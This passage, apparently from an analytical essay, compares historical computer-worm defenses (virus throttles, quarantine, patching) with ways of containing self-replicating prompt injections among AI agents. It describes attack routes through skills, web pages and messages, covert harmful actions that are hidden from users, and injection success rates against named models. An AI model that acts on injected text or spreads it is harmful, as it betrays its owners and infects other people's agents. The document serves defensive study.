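But people rarely needed to mail programs to each other, and those who did could put them in a compressed file. An agent that answers mail has to send replies all day. One OpenClaw owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can drive employees to tools with less oversight. A default container is therefore likely to last on agents that work on their own copies of files, but a rule requiring a person to approve every reply probably won't last on a busy mail agent.

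## Slowing and containing spread

Rate limiting caps how often a program may contact others, restart or repeat an action. It slows a worm even if nobody has recognized the attack, which gives people time to remove it. Few people will check every message their agent sends, but they might accept a limit that they notice only when the agent does something unusual.

### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy computer makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore proposed slowing only connections to new machines.

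*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. Connections to these machines pass immediately. Once the list is full, an attempt to reach any other machine waits in a queue. Every second, the throttle releases the attempt at the front of the queue and puts its address on the list in place of the oldest one. If 100 attempts are waiting, the throttle blocks all new connections.

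In normal use, the queue rarely held more than a handful of attempts, so a false alarm usually meant a short delay. A worm that tries 20 new addresses a second adds about 19 more attempts each second than the throttle releases, so the queue should fill in just over five seconds. In the tests, the throttle stopped a harmless imitation worm at that speed after 5.4 seconds and five connections. It stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, after a quarter of a second and one connection. But a worm that tries only one new machine a second never fills the queue.

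The throttle limits what leaves a computer, so it protects other computers, not the one it runs on. On a test network of 16 computers, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when none had the throttle. Installing it on a quarter or half of them made little difference to that time. With the throttle on three-quarters of the computers, Nimda had infected only about half of them after 20 minutes and hadn't infected them all after 70. Nimda couldn't spread at all when every computer had the throttle.

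Estimates of how much throttling could slow a worm differ. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) says that throttling every computer could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would still be exponential. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues) calculates a factor of 400 for Nimda, enough to stretch one day's spread to over a year. The estimates probably differ because they are based on different worms. Code Red, the model for Moore and colleagues' simulations, tried about ten addresses a second, while Balthrop and colleagues put Nimda's rate at about 400, so a cap of one per second would slow Nimda more.

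### Limits in Windows and on the iPhone

Microsoft included a cruder limit in Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004. Andersen and Abella (2004) explain in *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the update that Windows now limited how many outgoing connection attempts could be incomplete at once and queued the rest. A worm that guesses addresses makes many incomplete attempts because most of the addresses don't answer. The limit had no effect on a program that contacted only machines that answered.

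Microsoft expected the limit to slow some security tools, but it also affected other software. Paessler, which makes network-monitoring software, told customers that the limit of ten interfered with monitoring large networks and testing web servers under load. TorrentFreak reported that it could slow file-sharing programs such as BitTorrent. Both pointed readers to a free program that raised the limit by altering a Windows system file. Microsoft later removed the limit from Windows Vista, according to its *Notable Changes in Windows Server 2008 SP2 and Windows Vista SP2*.

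It is unclear whether the limit slowed any real worm. The 2004 update also included a firewall that blocked incoming connections to Windows file sharing by default, so the firewall could have caused any decline in worms instead.

Apple's restart delay in iOS 14 limits repeated attacks on one phone. Groß measured the delay on a Mac with a test program that crashed every time it started. Normally the system restarted the program every ten seconds. With the new setting, the first three restarts were ten seconds apart, then the delay doubled each time until it reached 20 minutes. At those intervals, an attacker who needs to crash a service 20 times would wait about three hours and 40 minutes instead of about three minutes.

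Attackers had been using crashes to work out where system code was in a phone's memory, which took about 20 messages. iOS 14 hinders this by moving the code after such a crash and by making the crashed process wait longer to restart. Apple applied the delay only to BlastDoor and the process that manages messages, where a longer wait inconveniences few people.

An agent doesn't crash when an injection fails, so a similar delay would need another trigger, such as a refusal by the model or a warning from a classifier. The harness could then make the sender wait longer after each suspicious message. This might have helped against *AgentWorm*, which succeeded more often when it could try up to three times. But delaying one sender wouldn't slow other infected senders, and an undetected injection wouldn't trigger the delay.

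### How fast a quarantine has to act

Moore and colleagues simulated attempts to block a worm across the internet after it had started to spread. The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 vulnerable computers, and each infected computer probed ten random addresses a second. They counted a defense as fully effective if, in 95% of runs, the worm infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable computers within 24 hours.

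One defense was address blocking, in which every computer refuses traffic from machines known to be infected. It worked only if it took effect within 20 minutes of each infection. About one in 12,000 internet addresses belonged to a vulnerable computer, so an infected machine making ten probes a second took about 20 minutes to find one. Blocking a machine before then therefore kept the reproduction number below one.

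The other defense was content filtering, which blocks traffic containing data characteristic of the worm. It could take up to two hours, because one description of the worm was enough to stop every copy. Against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, Moore and colleagues found that keeping infections to 10% required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes.

These figures assume that every computer takes part. When filters protected only the customer networks in three-quarters of the internet, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at just the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because nearly all traffic passed through those providers. But even filters at the 100 best-connected providers missed 0.3% of routes between networks, and a worm sending 100 probes a second spread through those routes to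 at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the filters reacted.

The simulations don't cover how to detect a worm in time. In the real Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days to rid most of the affected machines of the flaw.

### WannaCry's kill switch

Luck played a large part in ending WannaCry's first wave in 2017. Marcus Hutchins registered the web address in its code only to track infections, a common practice among researchers, and learned afterwards that this had stopped the worm. The worm's makers probably added the address check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests for any address. The registration didn't help people whose files the worm had already encrypted, and within days a version appeared that checked a different address, which another researcher registered.

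Defenders can't count on an attacker making such a mistake, but some agent attacks also depend on a single resource that defenders could take down, such as the attacker's server in *Share-Borne AI Virus* or the web page and the marketplace skill in *AgentWorm*. Taking it down would stop new infections by that route, although infected agents would keep the injection. If every message contains the full injection, there is no such resource to take down.

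### Caps on what an agent sends

For agents, the equivalent of the throttle is a limit on how many new people an agent can write to, posts it can publish, or files it can share in a given time. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a limit against a self-replicating prompt. The closest experiment is Zha and Wang's, which stopped the spread by removing an agent's permission to send messages altogether.

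In 2003, Williamson designed an email throttle that limited messages to new addresses. His later proposal for instant messaging, described in iTnews' *IM security*, is even closer to what agents would need. Even people with long contact lists chat regularly with only a few contacts. The throttle would keep a list of about five of these and allow messages to only a couple of others per day, with looser settings for the few users who needed them. A worm couldn't single out the listed contacts, so it would soon reach the limit. This would happen fastest on the accounts with the most contacts, which could otherwise spread the worm furthest.

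A cap like this would have stopped ILOVEYOU from mailing a whole address book at once. Rewording an injection might get an attacker past a filter that looks for injected text, but it wouldn't help them get around a limit on recipients. Mail can usually wait, so if the office manager's agent suddenly writes to 40 strangers, the mail service could hold the messages for an hour while a slower, more careful check runs, then deliver them if nothing is wrong.

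But Balthrop and colleagues point out that throttling works only if normal traffic differs significantly from a worm's. The manager's agent might send 150 invitations to the summer party in one afternoon, and the caterer's agent might answer new customers all day. The caterer will need an exception if the cap counts replies, but if it doesn't, a worm can spread by replying to strangers, as Explore.Zip did.

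Protecting only the best-connected accounts wouldn't contain a worm that answers recent mail. Balthrop and colleagues report that making the best-connected 10% of accounts immune would prevent an epidemic in an email network that linked people to the contacts in their address books, but that it would take about 87% in one that linked people who had recently exchanged mail. The worm would spread through the second kind of network.

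A more serious problem is that a worm may not need to send extra messages. Infected agents in *AgentWorm* added the injection to replies they were already sending. If the manager's agent did this, the copies would go mainly to regular contacts, and the throttle doesn't delay messages to them. The cap would still slow the worm's spread to new offices, but not within a group of people who write to each other every day.

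*AgentWorm*'s projection gives a rough idea of how strict a cap would have to be. If owners clear half of all infections per cycle, a limit of one contact per cycle ends the outbreak, but a limit of two doesn't. If they clear only 5%, the model implies a limit of about one contact every 12 cycles. Few owners would accept that for an agent that handles mail. The model also assumes random contacts, so it leaves out repeated exchanges between regular contacts, which the cap wouldn't restrict.

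Caps on new recipients satisfy premise 6 for agents with a narrow job. An agent that sends invoices to the accounts department never needs a new recipient, so its cap can be zero. For an agent that corresponds with the public, a cap high enough to let it do its job would stop mass mailings but probably not a worm that spreads slowly.

The mail service or chat platform is a better place for the cap than the agent's configuration file, because neither the owner nor the agent can change the settings there. Windows users could remove Microsoft's limit because it was in a file on their own computers. An agent's owner could likewise remove a cap from a configuration file, and an injection that can edit the file could remove it without the owner's knowledge.

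### How much time responders would have

Slammer spread far too fast for anyone to intervene. An agent's model takes seconds or minutes to read a message and write a reply, and many agents run only at set times. If an infection doubles every time the agents check their mail, it needs about 15 doublings to grow from one agent to the 40,000 in *AgentWorm*'s projection. That takes about two weeks if the agents check once a day, 15 hours if hourly, and 15 minutes if every minute.

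With daily checks, a security team could investigate and remove the injection by hand, but checks every minute would require an automatic defense, as a fast worm does. The reaction time also has to include detecting the outbreak, as Moore and colleagues' reaction times do. In an outbreak among carriers, most of those two weeks could pass before anyone saw a reason to investigate.

How quickly defenders must respond also depends on whether the injected text stays the same as it spreads. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, content filtering would be no better than address blocking, because each infected machine would need its own signature. For agents, address blocking would mean suspending each infected account before it passes the injection on, possibly within minutes. Content filtering would still allow a slower response to injections that agents copy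 word for word.

### Who could contain an outbreak

Moore and colleagues' simulations suggest looking for the few organizations that carry most of the traffic. For a mail worm, these include the large mail services, which can delay messages, search stored mail for known injections and suspend accounts. They already limit how much mail an account may send, mainly to prevent spam, but a worm that sends ten copies a day would stay well below those limits. Services with end-to-end encryption can't read messages to filter their content, but they could still count them and enforce a cap.

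How much an agent's developer can do depends on where the agent runs. Microsoft and Salesforce operate their agents on their own servers and could pause or repair all of them, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak. OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines, so its developers can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

Skill marketplaces are unusually well placed to slow the spread. Skills were the most successful route in *AgentWorm*, and a marketplace can withdraw a malicious skill for everyone at once. It could also limit how quickly a new skill reaches users until someone has reviewed it. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, relied on automated malware scanning and didn't require a review of the code. Withdrawing a skill doesn't remove installed copies, though, and the attacker can republish it under another name, much as Shai-Hulud kept returning to npm.

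The companies that serve the models are perhaps the closest equivalent of the 40 internet providers. Every email an agent reads passes through a model, whichever mail service delivered it. A company that serves millions of agents could look for text that appears in one customer's output and soon after in another customer's input and output. It could then block that text for all its customers, including those whose agents have no other protection.

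Repetition alone would be a poor test, because harmless text is also copied often. For example, many companies end every email with a confidentiality notice, which is then quoted in replies. The filter would have to distinguish these notices from text that instructs an agent to spread it, perhaps by having another model examine any text that recurred unusually often. The provider would also have to compare text across its customers' private mail, and some customers choose a provider because it promises not to keep their data.

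Coverage would also be incomplete, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can filter its input. Some people use these models through a shared service instead. *AgentWorm*, for example, used four of its five models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. Such a service could filter the text it handles.

Even the largest provider would have only part of the evidence. If the manager's agent runs on one company's model and the caterer's runs on a different company's, each company has records of only one side of the exchange. To recognize the worm, the two companies might have to compare suspicious text within hours, and that text would come from their customers' mail.

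## Repair by patches, training and warnings

Throttles and quarantines give defenders time to fix whatever let the worm in. On an ordinary computer, the fix is usually a patch, a change to a program's code that removes a flaw. The nearest equivalents for an agent are further training of its model and warnings in its instructions. Both can reach agents faster than patches reached computers, but neither removes the weakness completely.

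### Patches that came before the worms

Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry before each outbreak:

| Worm | Patch available | Outbreak | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 18, 2001 | July 19, 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
| WannaCry | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 |

The worms spread because so many people hadn't installed the patches. Some didn't know they had the flawed software. Windows 2000 Server installed Microsoft's web server by default, and other companies' products included the database software that Slammer attacked. Some administrators knew but put off patching, because a patch can break a machine that a business depends on. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP, so it didn't release a public patch for the flaw WannaCry used until the outbreak had begun. But most of the infected computers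 ran Windows 7, which already had a patch.

Microsoft gradually made security depend less on the owner. Windows Server 2003 left the web server out of a standard installation. The 2004 update to Windows XP turned on the firewall and urged owners to switch on automatic updates, and Windows 10 made updates hard to refuse. WannaCry's exploit didn't work on Windows 10, so the worm's small effect on that version is poor evidence that automatic updates helped. Automatic updates and the firewall probably help explain why fast worms were rare after 2004. But automatic updates can also spread worms, since Shai-Hulud spread through new releases that victims' machines installed automatically.

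### A flaw and a tendency

A patch for a buffer overflow typically makes the program check the length of incoming data before copying it. After that, no message can exploit the overflow, however the attacker writes it.

A language model follows injected text because it was trained to follow instructions. That ability is spread across billions of parameters, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can train the model further on examples of injected text it should ignore. This makes failures rarer, but nobody can list the texts that will still work.

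David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous for this reason. Security staff who know websites may expect a cure like the parameterised query and may build systems that depend on one. David C suggests comparing the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Companies should therefore distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and accept that some risk will remain. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

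A defense that fails rarely enough may be as useful as one that never fails. Encryption is breakable in principle, but people rely on it because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept this argument for encryption, but not for a defense that an attacker could overcome with a day's use of a cluster of processors. The value of a defense therefore depends on how rare its failures are and how hard an attacker has to work to find one.

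### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controlled something an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or part of a file. It earned a reward for making the defender fail, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

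Rewarding defenders for finishing the task is important, because a model could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to do anything. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities. If so, it reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL does, which resists injections well but completes fewer tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a very low average failure rate can therefore still fail fairly often against one kind of attack. The 0.05% also comes from a favorable test, because GPT-5.6 had trained on injections from the same attacker.

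A prompt injection can arrive directly in the conversation or indirectly in material that the agent fetches with a tool. Indirect injections matter more for the office manager's agent, which reads the caterer's message by calling a mail tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content.

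OpenAI's newer models show the same difference. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rate was 2.87% for indirect injections, nearly 300 times the 0.01% for direct ones. GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80% of indirect injections. OpenAI describes another model in the series, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

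Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but rated the model broadly comparable to earlier ones at resisting attacks on agents overall. According to figures Digital Applied (2026) takes from the same card, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8.

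These figures can't rank the companies, because each used its own tests.

### The public competition

A competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes allows a fairer comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reported in March 2026 that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for one place that an outsider could control, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then answered the user without revealing it.

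The participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro successfully at least once in all 37 of the main scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks on agents that used tools such as mail succeeded more often (4.8%) than attacks on coding agents (2.5%), so a low rate for coding can understate the risk to an office whose agents handle mail.

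More capable models were not reliably safer. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was also the most resistant, but across all the models the correlation was weak and could have been due to chance. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than capability.

Newer models resist attacks better. The researchers later ran about 2,700 of the successful attacks against every model in the competition and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are all higher than in the competition because every attack in this set had already worked on at least one model.

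The researchers call the competition's results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be better at writing injections. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red in a copy of the competition's environment, where it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. A stronger attacker could therefore exceed the competition's rates, which several hundred people achieved in a few weeks.

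### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests typically used lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software run with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and used much more computation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

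Two of the defenses add to the model's context. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

A fixed test measures how well a defense handles attacks written before the defense existed. A filter tested only on the original ILOVEYOU message would have scored perfectly, then missed some of the versions that followed. Training against GPT-Red avoids part of this problem because the attacker keeps changing during training. But once OpenAI releases the model, outsiders can keep adapting their attacks while the model stays the same until its next update.

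Nasr and colleagues didn't try to measure how much effort each defense adds for an attacker. A defense that makes an attack take a month instead of an hour would deter many people, even if it eventually fails. It would deter a worm's author less, because one successful text can work on every victim who uses the same model.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

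1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000 hostile messages, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition. On average, five would succeed, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%.

But attempts may not be independent. Suppose that one text in a hundred works half the time and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it to 1,000 agents running the same model has a 99% chance of redirecting none of them and a 1% chance of redirecting about 500. A sensible attacker would test the texts first and send only the one that works.

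The competition suggests this second picture is closer to the truth. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. So a text that has already worked once is far more dangerous than the average attempt. OpenAI also showed that practice helps an attacker. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order.

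Correlation between attempts can also help the defender. In *AgentWorm*, the first attempt on an agent running GLM-5 succeeded 48% of the time. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed in about 86% of trials, but the actual rate with up to three attempts was 56%. Part of the difference is because the attacker tried again only when the agent hadn't stored the injection, but most of it is probably because an agent that refuses a request once tends to refuse it again.

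For premise 4, the average from a safety test can therefore be the wrong number to use. At a 0.5% success rate, an infected agent has to reach 200 others to infect one, but with a text that works half the time, it has to reach only two. The competition didn't require an injection to copy itself, so a worm's success rate would probably be lower than one half, but it could still be far above the average.

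David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need practice, which may leave traces. This won't help a victim if the attacker practices on a private copy of the agent. If that copy uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, the provider might notice the practice. Attackers can avoid this by practicing on a model they have downloaded, but attacks developed that way transfer poorly to the strongest models. None of the competition attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a downloadable model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

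### Two warnings with different results

An agent's owner usually can't retrain its model but can add a warning to its instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a single paragraph that they hadn't refined. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request both to do something and to pass the request on. In their main test of harmful or unwanted actions, no messages spread to agents with this warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to rewrite its own instructions.

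The researchers then searched for messages that could get past the warning, using agents that ran Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried more than 150, and none spread beyond one hop. Only one reliably counted as a partial success, and it infected its first reader about 5% of the time.

*AgentWorm* tested three warnings based on ones that OpenClaw owners had published. Each included the one before it and added something more specific. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, by the route the injection took:

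| Warning | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| Be careful with outside content and actions | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Also treat outside text as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Also refuse outsiders' requests to change your configuration | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

With 180 trials per warning, the small change between the first two warnings could easily be chance, as could the rise from 65% to 75% for skills. The strongest warning clearly helped, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time, which gives 1.85 new infections per cycle at five contacts per cycle. In *AgentWorm*'s projection, owners would have to clear about 65% of infections per cycle to stop the spread.

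The two studies used different models for these tests. Haiku 4.5, one of the two main models in *Mind Viruses*, had resisted many harmful messages even without a warning, while some of the models in *AgentWorm* complied with almost anything.

The attacks also differed. In *Mind Viruses*, one agent had to persuade another through messages. In *AgentWorm*, the most successful route was a skill, whose setup instructions arrive with software the agent has already installed. A warning about strangers' messages doesn't address this route well, and attacks through skills still succeeded 50% of the time under the strongest warning.

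The warning in *AgentWorm* was less effective once an agent had accepted the injection, because both were then in the same configuration file. *AgentWorm* reports that the model typically gave them equal authority and followed the injection because its steps were more concrete. In *Mind Viruses*, the warned agents refused to put the messages in their instruction files. A warning is therefore most likely to work before the injection is stored, and an agent that accepts the injection once may lose most of the warning's protection.

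The wording of the warnings may matter as much as any of this. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the messages they were able to create spread only if copying was central to them, so a warning about copying targets something the attacker can't leave out. None of *AgentWorm*'s three warnings mentions copying, although its injection also has to include an instruction to pass it on. Nobody seems to have tested the *Mind Viruses* warning against *AgentWorm*, which would be a useful and inexpensive experiment. The warning might lower the success rate a lot, but the skill route would still be a hard test for it.

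Training can have the same effect as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved as though it always had the warning, and the researchers' search against it also failed. Training is more dependable because many owners won't write a warning themselves. Of 393 shared OpenClaw instruction files that *AgentWorm* examined, 55% contained no security rules.

### Scanning for known attacks

Antivirus programs have long searched files for signatures, which are pieces of code or data characteristic of a known virus. Virus writers responded by scrambling their code so that each copy looked different. Antivirus companies could then run a suspicious program in a controlled environment and watch what it did, because a scrambled virus still has to carry out its operations.

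Injected text is easier to vary because the same request can be worded in many ways. David C therefore advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. *AgentWorm*'s adapted attack got past Hermes Agent's scanner, which has more than 65 rules for spotting malicious skills. The instructions to spread the injection were in plain English, and no rule flagged them.

A scanner could use another model to interpret the instructions in a text, however they are worded. This is closer to watching a program run, but the second model can also make mistakes, and attackers can adapt to it as they did to PIGuard.

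If most copies of an injection are identical, signatures can still help end an outbreak, but they do little to prevent the next one.

### One update for every user

Agents have a clear advantage in how quickly repairs can reach them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to the agent in the company's Atlas browser after an automated attacker found a new class of injections. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and gave it to all Atlas users. The company can respond the same way to attacks it sees in real use.

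When the Slammer worm struck, the patch had been available for 185 days, but not everyone had installed it. A company that hosts a model can replace it for all its users at once, even if they don't know anything was wrong. But OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so each update makes attacks less likely to succeed, and more updates will be needed.

A model update also does not remove any injected instructions stored in the agent's files, so someone still has to delete them unless the new model ignores them.

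Self-hosted agents get less of this advantage. Their owners still benefit when the provider improves a hosted model they use, but an owner who runs a downloaded model has to replace it. Some developers stay on an older version of a hosted model because a new one may behave differently and break their product. Administrators delayed patches in 2001 for much the same reason.

Suppose an incomplete repair, such as a model update, cut the attack's success rate in *AgentWorm*'s projection from 63% to 10%. At five contacts per cycle, each infected agent would then cause 0.5 new infections per cycle instead of 3.15. The outbreak would shrink if owners cleared more than a third of infections per cycle, but it would still grow if they cleared only 5%. This estimate assumes that the update reaches nearly all agents and that the attacker has no new text that works as well as the old one did.

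### Premise 6 for repair

Repair is a small enough burden to satisfy premise 6, at least for hosted agents. Users seem to lose little when the model is trained, a warning is one paragraph long, and owners don't have to do anything to receive a central update.

Whether repair works depends on what it has to prevent. It can stop a worm by keeping the reproduction number below one, which only requires a model that usually refuses to copy injections. Premise 6 is therefore plausible for outbreaks among hosted agents whose provider retrains the model often and responds quickly to new attacks. It is doubtful for self-hosted agents on more compliant models. In *AgentWorm*, more than a third of attacks on such agents succeeded even with the strongest warning.

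Premise 6 fails for repair if an agent must never act on an injection, for example because a single mistake could empty a bank account. A server with the Code Red patch was safe from that flaw however many times the worm attacked it. Retraining doesn't guarantee that a model will resist every repeated injection, so an agent with access to the account still needs a spending limit that the model can't change.
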